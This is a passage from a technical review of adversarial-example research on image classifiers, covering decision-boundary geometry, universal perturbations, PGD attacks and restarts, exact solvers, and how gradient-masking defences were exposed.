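Random noise should have about √(200/3,072), or 0.25, of its length inside a subspace of this size, and the measurements matched this. The smallest adversarial changes had 0.64 of their length there for LeNet and 0.60 for NiN, while the difference between two photographs had only 0.10 and 0.09. In these two networks, real images differ less than chance would suggest in the directions that change the answer most easily. This bears on a question the linear account left open, which is why training produces weights that line up so poorly with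 real differences between images.

These results are consistent with the √(d/m) rule. A random subspace rarely overlaps much with the 200 special directions, so the decision boundary looks flat within it.

### One change that fools most images

If images share sensitive directions, a single fixed change might fool a classifier on many of them. *Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) found such changes, which fooled deep networks on most natural images. The paper suggested that the directions perpendicular to the decision boundary near many images mostly lie in one low-dimensional subspace.

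*Analysis of universal adversarial perturbations* (Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues, 2017) shows that a single change can fool a network on most images if the decision boundary is locally flat and the directions perpendicular to it all lie in an m-dimensional subspace. With lengths measured in units of the distance to the boundary, there is a change v of length at most √(em)/δ such that, on all but a share δ of images, either v or −v fools the network. A linear classifier with ten classes has m = 9, so a fairly small change is enough. For deep networks, m is typically much larger than the number of classes, and the bound is too large to explain the small changes that work in practice.

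They therefore added curvature. An image one unit from a flat boundary would never reach it by moving parallel to it. If the boundary instead curves around the image as part of a circle of radius R, moving in the same direction reaches it after √(2R − 1) units. With R = 50 that is about 10 units, compared with about 55 in a random direction for a CIFAR-10 image. If the boundary curves this way along the same directions near most images, a random vector drawn from those directions will fool the network on most of them.

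To test this, they used 100 training images to find the directions in which LeNet's boundary bent most toward the images on average. Random vectors from the subspace of those directions, at a fifth of the length that ordinary noise needs, fooled the network on nearly 85% of unseen images. The original search for universal changes did about as well but needed at least 2,000 training images. Vectors of the same length from the subspace of perpendicular directions did worse, which is the best evidence that curvature matters as well as alignment. Two universal changes drawn this way barely overlapped (below 0.1), so training a network to resist a few of them leaves many others.

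Universal changes can exist without curvature. Sutton and colleagues proved this for a completely flat boundary between two classes, each spread through a ball of radius 1. With 3,072-dimensional inputs and evenly spread classes, any change that pushes one random point 0.1 past the boundary also works on another random point of the same class with a probability of at least 95.8%. This is because, in high dimensions, nearly all points of a class lie at about the same distance from the boundary. It is hard to tell from experiments on LeNet how much of the effect in a large network comes from curvature and how much from these similar distances.

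Whether the changes computed for different images share directions also depends on how the network was trained. *A Method for Computing Class-wise Universal Adversarial Perturbations* (2019) found that in standard networks, most changes computed for single images lie in a small common subspace. In adversarially trained networks, the changes for different images do not share a direction.

### Counting the directions around one image

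In *The Space of Transferable Adversarial Examples*, Tramèr, Papernot and colleagues (2017) counted mutually perpendicular directions from a single image that each lead to a wrong answer within the same limit on perturbation size.

If the decision boundary is flat, the maximum number of mutually perpendicular steps that reach it can be calculated exactly. A step of length ε reaches a boundary at distance r only if the fraction of its length pointing straight at the boundary is at least r/ε. Across perpendicular steps, the squares of these fractions add up to at most 1, so at most (ε/r)² steps, rounded down, can reach the boundary. A budget ε of five times the distance gives a maximum of 25. The number therefore depends as much on the attacker's budget as on the network.

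On MNIST, Tramèr and colleagues allowed an ℓ2 change of 5, which is large (about 0.18 per pixel if spread evenly). For each image, they found on average 44 perpendicular directions that fooled one fully connected network, of which 25 also fooled a second, deeper one. A random change of length 5 within the span of these directions fooled the first network 99% of the time and the second 89%. With two convolutional networks, they found 15 directions, of which about 2 transferred.

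They also measured the distance between different models' boundaries. In most cases, along any of the directions tested, it was smaller than the distance from the image to either boundary. This fits the 2013 finding that enlarged changes transfer far more often than minimal ones. Even when one of the two networks was adversarially trained, the undefended network's nearest boundary was 1.64 from the image on average and the two boundaries were only 0.63 apart, well within the budget of 5. But adversarial examples do not always transfer, and they built a variant of MNIST on which none transferred between a linear and a quadratic model.

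In 2026, Paiton and colleagues pointed out a flaw in the counts. After computing the directions, the program clipped pixel values to the valid range, which changed the directions. When Paiton's group repeated the procedure on 100 MNIST images, no pair of directions was still exactly perpendicular. The figures of 44 and 25 are therefore rough. The flaw affects the high success rates inside the span less, because those rates come from the networks' actual outputs.

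### Fifty directions from each image

Paiton and colleagues enforced the limits on pixel values during the search. For each image, an optimiser looks for the shortest change that gives a wrong answer, then repeatedly looks for the shortest such change perpendicular to all the previous ones. They ran this on 100 CIFAR-10 test images, ten per class, using ResNet-50 and the larger WideResNet-70-16. For each design, they tested one network with standard training and one with adversarial training at an ℓ2 budget of 0.5.

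The search found 50 directions for every image and stopped there only to save computing time. With a single flat boundary, it would fail at the second step, because every direction perpendicular to the shortest path runs parallel to the boundary. A linear classifier with ten classes has nine flat boundaries around an image, so the search would find at most nine directions, apart from small effects of the pixel limits. Finding 50 directions in which the boundary is close requires a boundary that curves or consists of many pieces.

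The paper gives the accuracy of the ResNet-50 networks at several lengths of change. Translated into numbers of images, out of the 100, whose boundary lies within that length, the figures are:

| ℓ2 length | Standard, 1st direction | Standard, 10th direction | Adversarially trained, 1st | Adversarially trained, 10th |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 46 | 12 | 5 | 0 |
| 0.25 | 98 | 89 | 12 | 0 |
| 0.5 | 100 | 100 | 28 | 4 |
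| 1 | 100 | 100 | 60 | 19 |
| 2 | 100 | 100 | 97 | 81 |

For the standard network, every image had ten perpendicular directions in which a mild change of 0.5 caused a misclassification. Adversarial training moved the boundary several times farther away in all of these directions. The changes needed to cross the boundary were still hard to see at the fiftieth direction in the standard network, but became visible at about the twentieth in the adversarially trained one.

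The researchers also checked the space between these directions. They drew 100 random directions from the span of the first few, then of more, up to all 50, and measured the distance to the boundary along each. The distance grew slowly and smoothly as they added dimensions, with most of the growth in the first few. The boundary was only occasionally much farther away between two of the original directions. These results are hard to reconcile with isolated pockets, or with a 2019 idea that the boundary reaches toward images in sharp spikes.

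Their curvature measurements needed a new calculation. Suppose F is the correct class's logit minus that of one other class, so that the boundary between the two is the set where F = 0. Paiton and colleagues solve this equation for one input coordinate, which turns the boundary into the graph of a function g of the other n − 1. The principal curvatures are then the eigenvalues of

s = −(I + ∇g ∇gᵀ)⁻¹ H_g / √(1 + |∇g|²)

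where ∇g is the gradient of g, H_g its Hessian and I the identity matrix. The expression becomes much simpler if one first rotates the coordinates so that the solved one points along the gradient of F. Then ∇g is zero, and the curvatures are the eigenvalues of F's Hessian, restricted to the other n − 1 directions and divided by the length of F's gradient.

A sphere of radius r is a simple test because every curvature must equal 1/r. The new formula was correct to within rounding error. A formula from earlier work on universal perturbations, which also appears in the 2017 study of classification regions, was off by between 0.64 and about 150,000. It uses the gradient without scaling it to length 1, so it is right only when the gradient already has that length. A second older formula, from 2016, does scale the gradient, and its errors in the test are exactly those caused by including one extra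 curvature of zero in the average. That extra zero hardly matters among thousands of directions, so the paper's criticism of this formula is too harsh.

The new formula also has an error, a wrong index in one term of the printed expression for H_g. Testing the formula on a sphere does not expose the error, because the term is zero there. The term is also zero in the rotated coordinates. The 2017 curvature values may still be correct if the program scaled the gradient properly, a possibility that Paiton and colleagues acknowledge. The findings based on counting wrong answers do not depend on any of these formulas.

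They measured curvature at boundary points near 50 images, in ResNet-50 networks with a smooth activation function in place of the ReLU. At every point, the boundary bent toward the image in some directions and away in others. The standard network's boundary bent away on average, as in 2017. The boundary bent most in the directions the search had found and less in random ones. Adversarial training made the boundary flatter, especially close to the images. The training method affected the boundary's distance and curvature much more than the network's design or its accuracy on ordinary images did.

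The search takes one direction at a time, so the distances it finds are upper limits, and a better optimiser might find closer boundary points. A more serious limitation is that the recorded distances between the axes include only boundary points that are valid images. In the larger subspaces, these covered as little as 40% of the random directions for the standard network and 60% for the adversarially trained one. The rest reached the edge of the valid range without an error, so the smooth growth of distance describes only the directions that do lead to one. On MNIST, where most pixels are already pure black or white, 90% of the random directions left the valid range in a subspace of only six dimensions. The check on curvature in the larger network covered only ten images.

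### Bent responses in single units

Curvature can be helpful in the responses of single units, which an earlier study by Dylan Paiton and others, *Selectivity and robustness of sparse coding networks* (2020), examined. In an ordinary unit, which adds up weighted inputs and applies an activation function, the inputs that give the same response form flat sheets perpendicular to the weights. Adding a large unrelated pattern to the unit's preferred one does not change its response. In a sparse coding network, units inhibit one another, which bends the sheets, so a unit responds less when the input also contains patterns that other units prefer. The most efficient attack runs perpendicular to the sheets. When they are bent, the attack has to add or remove something close to the unit's preferred pattern, which a person is more likely to notice.

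This resembles the behaviour of the radial basis function network of 2014, whose confidence dropped in every direction away from a learned centre. It also shows why "flatter is safer" holds only for the boundary between classes. A unit whose response bends away from unrelated patterns is harder to manipulate, but a class boundary that bends in around an image gives an attacker more directions in which to change the image's class. The 2026 measurements cover only the boundary, so they don't test whether networks of such units have flatter boundaries.

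## Searching for the lowest confidence near an input: basins and saddle points, from 2017

To attack one image, nobody needs a map of the whole decision boundary. The attacker needs one wrong answer within reach, and the surest way to get it is to look for the lowest point of the surface inside the perturbation budget:

minimise m(x + δ) over every change δ with ‖δ‖ ≤ ε and valid pixel values

An attack can succeed exactly when this lowest margin is negative.

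The surface usually has far too many facets to check every one. Croce and Hein (2018), in *A randomized gradient-free attack on ReLU networks*, note that finding the smallest successful change is NP-hard, so no known method solves every case without the work growing very rapidly with the size of the network. Attackers therefore move downhill from some starting point and hope that the point where they stop is about as low as any other. From 2017 on, researchers tested how well founded that hope is.

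### One step of the attack

The standard way to walk downhill is projected gradient descent. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, wrote it in terms of the loss, so their version climbs:

xᵗ⁺¹ = Π( xᵗ + α sign(∇ₓL(xᵗ, y)) )

- xᵗ is the altered image after t steps.
- L(xᵗ, y) is the network's loss on that image when the correct label is y, and ∇ₓL is its gradient over the pixels, with the weights fixed.
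- The sign function turns each entry of the gradient into +1, −1 or 0, so every pixel value with a nonzero slope moves by the same amount, however steep or gentle the slope.
- The step size α sets that amount.
- Π is the projection. For an ℓ∞ budget, it takes every value that has strayed more than ε from the original and puts it back at the limit.

The fast gradient sign method of 2014 takes a single step of size ε from the original image. *Provably Minimally-Distorted Adversarial Examples* (Carlini, Katz and colleagues, 2017) traces the repeated version to a 2016 method by Kurakin and others, which starts at the original image. Mądry and colleagues start at a random point inside the box, so they can rerun the attack from other random points and keep the worst result.

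### The search on the toy surface

On the toy surface m = 4(x1² − x2²), plain descent from (1, 0) moves toward the saddle at the origin, as noted in the first section, although the nearest boundary point is only 0.71 away. The slope in the x2 direction is zero everywhere on the x1 axis, so the search stays on that axis. It slows as the slope along the axis shrinks, and converges to the saddle, where the confidence is 50%.

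If the search starts at (1, 0.01) instead, each small step shrinks x1 and enlarges x2 by about the same proportion, so their product stays near 0.01. The path bends away only when it is close to the saddle. It then crosses the boundary where both coordinates are about 0.1, having taken a long, indirect route.

| Start | Rule | Where the search meets the boundary | Distance from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
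| (1, 0) | Plain descent | Only at the saddle, (0, 0) | 1.00 |
| (1, 0.01) | Plain descent | Near (0.1, 0.1) | 0.90 |
| (1, 0.01) | Sign steps | Near (0.505, 0.505) | 0.70 |

The last row shows the shortest possible route. At (1, 0.01) the gradient is (8, −0.08), and plain descent moves a hundred times faster in x1 than in x2. The sign function discards that ratio, so both coordinates change at the same rate and the search moves diagonally toward the nearest boundary point. Sign steps don't help at exactly (1, 0), because the sign of the x2 slope is zero there.

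A random starting point will practically never lead to the saddle, because only points with x2 exactly zero do, and they form a line with no area.

With an ℓ∞ budget of 0.6 around (1, 0), sign steps from the centre end at (0.4, 0), on the edge of the box, where the one-step attack also landed. The surface still slopes down to the left there, but the projection cancels every further step, so the search is stuck at a confidence of 65%. From a random start, the search ends in the corner (0.4, 0.6) if x2 is above zero and in (0.4, −0.6) if x2 is below zero. The classifier is wrong at both corners, with a margin of −0.8. Within the box, the surface has two equally deep basins whose lowest points are 1.2 apart, and the stuck point (0.4, 0) is the lowest point on the ridge between them.

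If the steps are too short, the search runs out of iterations before it reaches the bottom of a basin, and if they are too long, it can jump back and forth across a narrow one. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* recommends plotting the loss at every iteration for a single input, and trying a smaller step if the attack doesn't make fairly steady progress.

### A hundred thousand starts

Mądry and colleagues ran the restart test on real networks, some with standard training and some adversarially trained. They took five images from MNIST and CIFAR-10 and ran PGD from 100,000 random points in the box around each image until the loss stopped rising.

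For each image and network, the 100,000 final losses were tightly bunched, with no extreme outliers. But pairs of end points were about as far apart as two random points in the box (an ℓ2 distance of about 1.4 for a CIFAR-10 image at the usual budget of 8/255), and the angles between the changes to the image were close to 90°. Along the straight line between two end points, the loss was highest at the ends and dipped in the middle, where it was still well above the loss at a random point in the box.

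The toy box behaves the same way. Along the line from (0.4, 0.6) to (0.4, −0.6), the loss is highest at the two corners, where it is 1.17, and falls to 0.42 at the pass between them. At the original point (1, 0), the loss is only 0.02.

The natural interpretation is that the surface around a real image has many basins of about equal depth, so it hardly matters which one the attack reaches. Mądry and colleagues conjectured that no gradient-based attack would find much lower points than PGD does, and called PGD a "universal" adversary among such attacks.

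However, a search from random starts finds only basins with a wide catchment, the set of starting points from which the search runs down into the basin. Suppose one much deeper basin had a catchment filling a millionth of the box. There would be a 90% chance that all 100,000 starts missed it. In high dimensions, even a wide region can fill far less than a millionth of the box. One that spans 99% of the box's width along each of the 3,072 dimensions of a CIFAR-10 image fills only about 4 parts in 10¹⁴ of its volume. The experiment therefore can't rule out deeper basins that gradients rarely lead to. Mądry and colleagues acknowledged this, but replied that such basins would be hard for any attacker using gradients to find. They compared the situation to cryptography, which considers only attackers with limited computing power.

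### What exact solvers found

An exact solver can check a small ReLU network for basins that a search missed. Each ReLU is either on or off, and the network is linear for any fixed combination of these states. The solver works through the combinations, discarding those it can rule out, until it finds an adversarial example or proves that none exists.

Carlini and colleagues used such a solver on an MNIST network with fewer than 100 hidden units. For each of ten digits, they looked for the smallest change that produced each of the nine wrong labels. They compared the results with those of the Carlini–Wagner attack, a gradient method that also tries to minimise the change. For ℓ∞ changes, the solver finished in 38 of the 90 cases, and the true minimum was on average 11.6% smaller than the attack's result. On an adversarially trained copy of the network, it finished in 81 cases, and the average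 difference was nearly the same. They took this as support for the conjecture about gradient attacks.

In some individual cases, however, the true minimum distance was 30% or 40% smaller than the one the descent found, because the descent had started in the wrong direction and ended in a worse basin. Taking a small step toward the true nearest example first was enough for the descent to find it. Taking random steps first did not help much, as one would expect if only a small region of starting points leads to the better basin.

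*Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming* (2017) compares an exact solver with PGD. The table covers four MNIST networks of the same design, each trained to keep a provable upper bound on its worst-case loss low for one perturbation budget. The last column is calculated from the others and excludes digits that the network misclassified before any attack.

| ℓ∞ budget | Error on unaltered digits | Error under PGD | True worst-case error | Share of attackable digits that PGD found |
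|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.89% | 4.11% | 4.38% | 89% |
| 0.2 | 4.23% | 9.54% | 10.68% | 82% |
| 0.3 | 11.40% | 22.70% | 25.79% | 79% |
| 0.4 | 26.13% | 39.22% | 48.98% | 57% |

PGD nearly always succeeded on digits whose nearest adversarial example was close, but failed far more often when that distance was only just inside the budget. In those cases, misclassified inputs fill only a small part of the box, so few starting points lead to them. This suggests that a network could look robust without being so if training pushed its adversarial examples out to just inside the tested budget. More random starts would probably have found adversarial examples for some of the missed digits, so the table doesn't show the best that gradient attacks can do.

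On a CIFAR-10 network with 107,496 hidden units and a budget of 8/255, PGD produced an error of 76.52%, about one point below the true error, which the solver bounded between 77.29% and 77.60%. However, the network already misclassified 72.93% of unaltered images, leaving only 27.07% to attack.

The number of random starts can greatly change the measured accuracy. Mosbach, Andriushchenko and colleagues (2018), in *Logit Pairing Methods Can Fool Gradient-Based Attacks*, trained an MNIST network with a penalty on large logits and attacked it at a budget of 0.3. With the usual 40 steps of 0.01, its accuracy under PGD was 70.6%. Those steps can shift a pixel by at most 0.4, while the box is 0.6 wide, so a run that starts near one side may never reach the other. With 200 larger steps, accuracy fell to 39.0%, and with 10,000 random starts, to 5.0%. On some digits, nearly all starts ended at a loss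 too low for a misclassification and only a few reached a wrong answer, unlike the tightly bunched losses that Mądry and colleagues saw.

That penalty had made the surface unusually rough. But even an ordinary adversarially trained network in the same tests fell from 95.2% to 92.7% with the stronger settings and to 88.0% with 10,000 starts.

Changing the search rule can also help. Croce and Hein's attack solves the problem inside one linear facet after another, without using gradients. It found smaller changes than the Carlini–Wagner attack in 17 of 18 experiments, by up to 9%. In *Activation-Descent Regularization for Input Optimization of ReLU Networks* (2024), a search method designed for ReLU networks fooled an adversarially trained MNIST network 27.93% of the time, compared with 4.92% for PGD.

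These results support a weaker version of the 2017 conjecture. PGD usually gets close to the lowest confidence within the budget, but it fails on a minority of vulnerable images. It misses more of them when the surface is rough or the misclassified points lie close to the edge of the budget. The exact comparisons come from small networks, mostly on MNIST.

### When a surface has saddles and peaks at all

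The toy search failed at a saddle point, so it matters whether the response surface of a real network has any. In *Analysis of the Geometric Structure of Neural Networks and Neural ODEs*, Kuehn and Kuntz (2026) proved the theorem given in the first section, which rules out points of zero slope, including saddles, in certain networks whose layers never widen. They also classified the networks that do widen.

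Their classification uses Morse functions. A smooth function is a Morse function if its Hessian has no zero eigenvalue at any point of zero slope. Every such point is then a clean peak, basin or saddle, and the surface has no flat troughs or ledges. For networks that widen, Kuehn and Kuntz distinguish two cases:

- In a network that widens to more units than it has inputs and then narrows, each output is a Morse function for all weights except a set of zero volume. It may still have no points of zero slope.
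- In a network with a bottleneck (a layer narrower than some layer before it and some layer after it), all cases can occur, including flat troughs.

The absence of critical points severely limits what a network can represent. For example, Kuehn and Kuntz proved that any smooth function without critical points must differ from the squared distance to a given centre by at least r²/2 somewhere within distance r of that centre. If the difference were smaller everywhere in that ball, the function would be lower at the centre than anywhere on the boundary. Its minimum over the ball would then lie inside the boundary and would be a critical point.

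The same reasoning rules out the isolated pockets of error that researchers imagined in 2013, if the network has two classes and no critical points. The margin would have a lowest point inside any closed pocket of wrong answers, and that point would be a critical point. Descent on such a surface can always continue unless it hits the edge of the budget.

These theorems do not cover three features of practical attacks. First, the ReLU has a kink at zero and is flat below it, so it is neither smooth nor strictly monotone. A ReLU network can produce the margin |x1| − |x2| exactly, and that surface has a pass at the origin, as the toy surface does, but no gradient there. Second, the theorems cover only open regions, which have no edges, whereas an attack's budget does. The search on the toy box got stuck on an edge, at a point where the gradient was (3.2, 0). Sign steps drive pixel values toward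 their limits, so a real attack spends much of its time at edges. Third, the result for widening networks lets every weight vary freely, whereas a convolutional image classifier applies the same few weights at every position in the image. Such networks occupy a set of zero volume among all possible weight matrices, and the result leaves sets of zero volume open.

Theory therefore allows saddles near real images but does not show that they are common. Researchers have counted saddles mainly in the loss surface over a network's weights. *Identifying and attacking the saddle point problem in high-dimensional non-convex optimization* (2014) reports that, among points of zero slope on this surface for small networks, those with higher loss have a larger share of directions in which the loss decreases. Comparable counts over inputs, near real photographs, are hard to find.

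The restart experiment offers some indirect evidence. If a smooth surface has two separate basins, every path between them has to climb over something, and the lowest such crossing is a saddle, either in the interior of the box or on its edge. Many separate basins thus imply many passes. How often a search gets stuck at one is another matter. The starting points that lead exactly into a clean saddle fill no volume, as on the toy surface, so the likelier cost for an attack with random starts is delay. (Mądry and colleagues call adversarial training itself a "saddle point problem", because it minimises over the weights what the attacker maximises over the input. That name doesn't refer to saddles on the response surface.)

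### Which slope to follow, and toward which class

With two classes, the gradients of the loss and of the margin point along the same line, and the sign function discards their lengths. PGD therefore takes the same steps with either one, as long as the computer doesn't round a tiny gradient to zero. With more classes, the directions differ. The gradient of the loss is

∇L = Σ p_j (∇z_j − ∇z_y), summed over the wrong classes j

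where z_y is the correct class's logit and p_j is the network's current confidence in class j. Following it is a compromise among the directions toward all the wrong classes, weighted by how plausible the network finds each of them. Following the margin means heading for the leading wrong class only. The Carlini–Wagner attack also works on logits. It picks a target class t and minimises the amount by which the highest other logit exceeds t's, or zero if t is already on top. According to Carlini and colleagues, its designers used logits in place of softmax outputs because they gave better results.

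An attacker who targets the wrong class with the highest logit may miss a nearer one. Suppose class A's logit is 2 below the correct class's and the gap closes at a rate of 1 per unit of distance, while class B's is 5 below and the gap closes at a rate of 10. Class A is then 2 units away and class B is half a unit away.

Melamed, Yehudai and Shamir (2024), in *MALT Powers Up Adversarial Attacks*, built this calculation into an attack. For each wrong class j, it divides the gap between the logits by the length of the difference between their gradients:

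distance to class j ≈ (z_y − z_j) / ‖∇z_y − ∇z_j‖

For a linear classifier and an ℓ2 budget, this is the exact distance to the boundary with class j. (The printed formula has the opposite sign, so taking its minimum, as described in the text, would select the farthest class, but the surrounding explanation makes clear that the nearest is meant.) MALT computes the score for the 100 classes with the highest logits, then runs PGD with an adaptive step size toward the nine with the best scores.

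Melamed and colleagues compared MALT with AutoAttack, a standard set of four attacks, on nine adversarially trained networks. AutoAttack also tries nine target classes, but picks them by logit alone. Robust accuracy was between 0 and 0.07 percentage points lower under MALT. On the ImageNet network with the highest robust accuracy, it was 59.84% under MALT and 59.90% under AutoAttack, a difference of three images out of 5,000. In two examples, the target class for which the attack succeeded had only the 18th and the 52nd highest logit. MALT needs about 1,900 passes through the network per image in the worst case, compared with 9,727 for AutoAttack, and it ran about five times faster on ImageNet. Scoring all 1,000 ImageNet classes instead of the top 100 did not change the result.

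MALT ranks the classes once, at the original image, so it works only if the gradients stay roughly the same all the way to the adversarial example. Bartlett, Bubeck and Cherapanamjeri proved this near-linearity for random networks but left the question open for trained ones. Melamed and colleagues call the relevant distances "mesoscopic", meaning long enough to cross many facets but short compared with the distances over which the surface becomes thoroughly irregular. They measured how much the gradient changes, relative to its initial length, along a path of 100 equal steps inside the budget. It hardly changed in random directions. Along the gradient, each step changed it very little, but the changes added up to a larger total.

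That total was about the same for a CIFAR-100 network as for an ImageNet network with 49 times as many inputs. A near-linear surface should give a total that doesn't grow with the number of inputs, so this result is some evidence for the linear account. But both networks came from a leaderboard of robust models, so the test doesn't show that the surfaces of networks with standard training are equally close to linear. On one image where AutoAttack had failed to fool the network, the logits followed a visibly more curved path than usual. Melamed and colleagues suspect that the surface is less linear around such images.

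Their score also doesn't quite match the tests. It uses the ℓ2 distance formula, but every budget in the comparison was ℓ∞, for which the matching slope is the sum of the absolute values of the gradient difference's entries.

### Whether the path of an attack reveals robustness

PGD produces a series of images, along which the loss climbs. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026) tested whether a network can be judged from the way its loss climbs along that path, without searching for the worst case. The tests used Fashion-MNIST, a set of small grey pictures of clothing. Durgule compared three versions of one small convolutional network, one with standard training and two with adversarial training at ℓ∞ budgets of 0.1 and 0.2, and recorded 20-step PGD paths for 3,000 correctly classified pictures per network.

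The two adversarially trained networks had similar average loss curves, which ended at 0.388 and 0.440, but their robust accuracies at a budget of 0.2 were 8.35% and 68.24%. Durgule concluded that the shape of the path is a poor indicator of robustness.

The comparison is weaker than it seems, because he recorded those loss curves at a budget of 0.1, where the two networks have robust accuracies of 72.98% and 75.26%, so one would expect similar curves. The paths did differ in the cosine similarity between successive gradients (1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles). At the first step, it averaged 0.76 for the network trained at 0.1 and 0.20 for the one trained at 0.2. The slope therefore changed direction more at the start of the attack for the network that withstood the larger budget. This is evidence against any simple rule that a straighter path means a safer network,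 although it comes from one small design on one dataset.

The experiment does show that a search within one budget reveals little about the surface beyond it. For the network trained at 0.1, doubling the budget cut robust accuracy from about 73% to about 8%, and the gentle loss curve up to 0.1 gave no indication of this drop.

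## Defences that hid the slope, and the tests that exposed them, from 2017

Gradient masking makes a network look robust when it is not. The local gradient is useless to an attacker, although the network misclassifies some nearby inputs. Many defences published in 2017 and 2018 worked this way, mostly without their designers realising it.

A small ripple in the surface is enough. Let s be the distance that an attacker has moved an image along one line, and suppose the margin on that line is

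m(s) = 4 − 8s + 0.2 sin(100s)

The first two terms fall steadily to the right, and the last adds a ripple only 0.2 high. With a budget of 0.6, the attacker can reach s = 0.6, where the margin is −0.86 and the answer is wrong. But at the image, the ripple has a slope of +20 and the other terms a slope of −8, for a total of +12. An attacker who takes a step of 0.6 down this slope moves left, to a margin of 8.86. The ripple makes the gradient larger and reverses its direction, but barely changes where the wrong answers are.

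### Bumps around the training images

Tramèr, Kurakin and colleagues (2017), in *Ensemble Adversarial Training*, found bumps like this in real networks. They studied a form of adversarial training that needs little computation because it attacks each training image with only a single gradient step. A network can do well at this by learning to resist every change within the budget, or by bending the surface near the images so that a single step produces a harmless change.

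Their main example was Inception v3, an ImageNet network that two of them, Kurakin and Goodfellow, had helped to train in this way in earlier work, with budgets of up to 16/256. A one-step attack reached 19% of the loss that a multi-step attack found on a standard network of the same design, but only 7% on the network trained this way. As in the example above, the gradient was larger but less useful to an attacker. Its average length was 0.17, compared with 0.10 in the standard network, so the surface near the images was not flat. The table gives the share of test images that each network misclassified.

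| Attack | Standard network | Network trained on one-step attacks |
|---|---|---|
| None | 22.0% | 22.0% |
| One gradient step | 69.6% | 26.6% |
| One step computed on a different network (Inception v4) | 43.8% | 36.3% |
| Two gradient steps | 86.3% | 58.3% |
| A random step, then one gradient step | 80.0% | 64.8% |

On the standard network, two gradient steps did more damage than a random step followed by a gradient step. On the trained network, the random step followed by a gradient step did more damage, so the gradient at the image was a worse choice of first step than a random direction. The random step helps because it moves the image off the bump. In the example with the ripple, the slope has the right sign at about 63% of points.

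Tramèr and colleagues proposed training partly on images altered to fool other, fixed networks, because the network in training cannot weaken those attacks. This lowered the highest error under transferred attacks from 40.8% to about 34%. Attackers with full access still did about as well as before if they used several steps or a random first step. The same failure, called catastrophic overfitting, later appeared in other fast forms of adversarial training.

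### Outputs too confident to attack

A surface can also be too flat for an attack to find its slope, as the toy surface was when its margin was ten times as large. The gradient of the loss has a term for each wrong class, multiplied by the network's confidence in that class. Ordinary 32-bit arithmetic cannot store positive numbers below about 10⁻⁴⁵, so once the margin exceeds roughly 104, the computer rounds every term to zero and PGD never leaves its starting point. Scaling up the logits is enough to cause this without changing any of the network's predictions. Withstanding PGD in this way therefore doesn't show that the network is robust.

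Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, demonstrated the effect on a CIFAR-10 network with 81.30% accuracy on unaltered images. Almost every entry of its gradient was zero, and PGD had little effect. After they divided the logits by a constant, the same attack worked. They then designed a loss that ignores the scale of the logits, the difference of logits ratio (DLR):

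DLR = −(z_y − highest other logit) / (highest logit − third-highest logit)

For logits of 10, 6 and 2, with the first class correct, this loss is −4/8, or −0.5. It is still −0.5 if the logits are 1,000, 600 and 200. The denominator is the gap between the highest and third-highest logits. If it used the second-highest instead, it would cancel the numerator whenever the network was right, and the loss would be constant at −1. An attack using the ordinary loss left the network with 79.67% accuracy, and an attack using a version of this loss left it with 41.16%.

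### Steps, random draws and long loops

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, examined all nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading conference, that claimed to resist attackers with full access but offered no mathematical proof. Seven relied on hidden gradients. Within the limits that each paper had set for the attacker, the researchers broke six of the seven completely and one partly. The table shows four of them.

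| Defence | What hid the gradient | Accuracy its designers reported | Accuracy under the new attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding plus adversarial training (CIFAR-10) | Step-like encoding of pixel values | 80% | 30% |
| Image repair by patching or smoothing (ImageNet) | Non-differentiable operations and random choices | Over 60% | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding (ImageNet) | Random choices | 32.8% | 0% |
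| PixelDefend (CIFAR-10) | A long repair loop | 46% | 9% |

Thermometer encoding replaces each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes six ones followed by four zeros. Its designers wanted to break the near-linear behaviour that Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed for adversarial examples in 2014. A small change to a pixel usually leaves the row unchanged, but an entry flips when the value crosses a threshold. The response surface becomes a staircase, with zero slope on each step and no defined slope at the edges, though small changes to the input can still lead to wrong answers.

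To attack thermometer encoding, Athalye and colleagues computed the network's output with the real staircase function but computed the gradient as if the staircase were a ramp. They called this method Backward Pass Differentiable Approximation. It also works on the many defences that clean up an image and return something close to the original, because the attacker can compute the gradient as if the cleaning left the image unchanged. Each gradient is slightly wrong, so the attack takes more steps. Without adversarial training, the encoded network's accuracy fell to 0%, from 50% in the designers' test. With adversarial training, it kept 30%, compared with 47% for adversarial training alone in the same study, so the encoding had made the network less robust.

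Some defences make random choices that give the network a slightly different surface on every run. The gradient from one run partly reflects that run's random choices, so a step along it may do little on the next. Attackers can get around this by averaging the gradient over many runs, because the average of the slopes equals the slope of the average surface. The noise in the average shrinks as one over the square root of the number of runs. For one defence, which switched off units at random inside the network, averaging over ten runs was enough to bring accuracy to 0%.

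Random resizing had about 12,500 possible patterns. Its designers had attacked a few fixed ones and dismissed an attack over many more as computationally impossible. Athalye and colleagues drew patterns at random during the attack, and the network gave every image the wrong label they had chosen for it. They counted an attack as successful only if the network was wrong on all ten runs.

PixelDefend and Defense-GAN repaired each image before classifying it, by moving it toward the data manifold, the low-dimensional set near which natural images lie. The repair runs a network many times in a row, and a gradient computed back through that many stages tends to become extremely small or extremely large. Athalye and colleagues defeated PixelDefend by ignoring the repair when they calculated the gradient. Their attack on Defense-GAN, tested on MNIST, only partly succeeded, leaving 55% accuracy.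 They also found adversarial examples among the images that Defense-GAN's generator can produce. A perfect repair would leave those images unchanged, so the remaining accuracy came from flaws in the repair.

The two defences that did not hide their gradients were adversarial training, as Mądry and colleagues had proposed it, and a variant of it.

### Five warning signs

Athalye and colleagues listed results that should make a tester suspect the gradient:

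- A one-step attack does better than a multi-step attack. The multi-step search has probably got stuck.
- An attack with query access or a transferred attack does better than one with full access. The attacker with full access can do everything the other can, so the extra information must be misleading.
- An attack with no limit on the size of the change fails on some images. An unlimited attacker can replace the image altogether, so every attack should succeed eventually.
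- Random sampling finds wrong answers where a gradient attack does not. Random changes are a very inefficient search in high dimensions, as the noise tests in an earlier section showed.
- A larger budget does not produce more errors.

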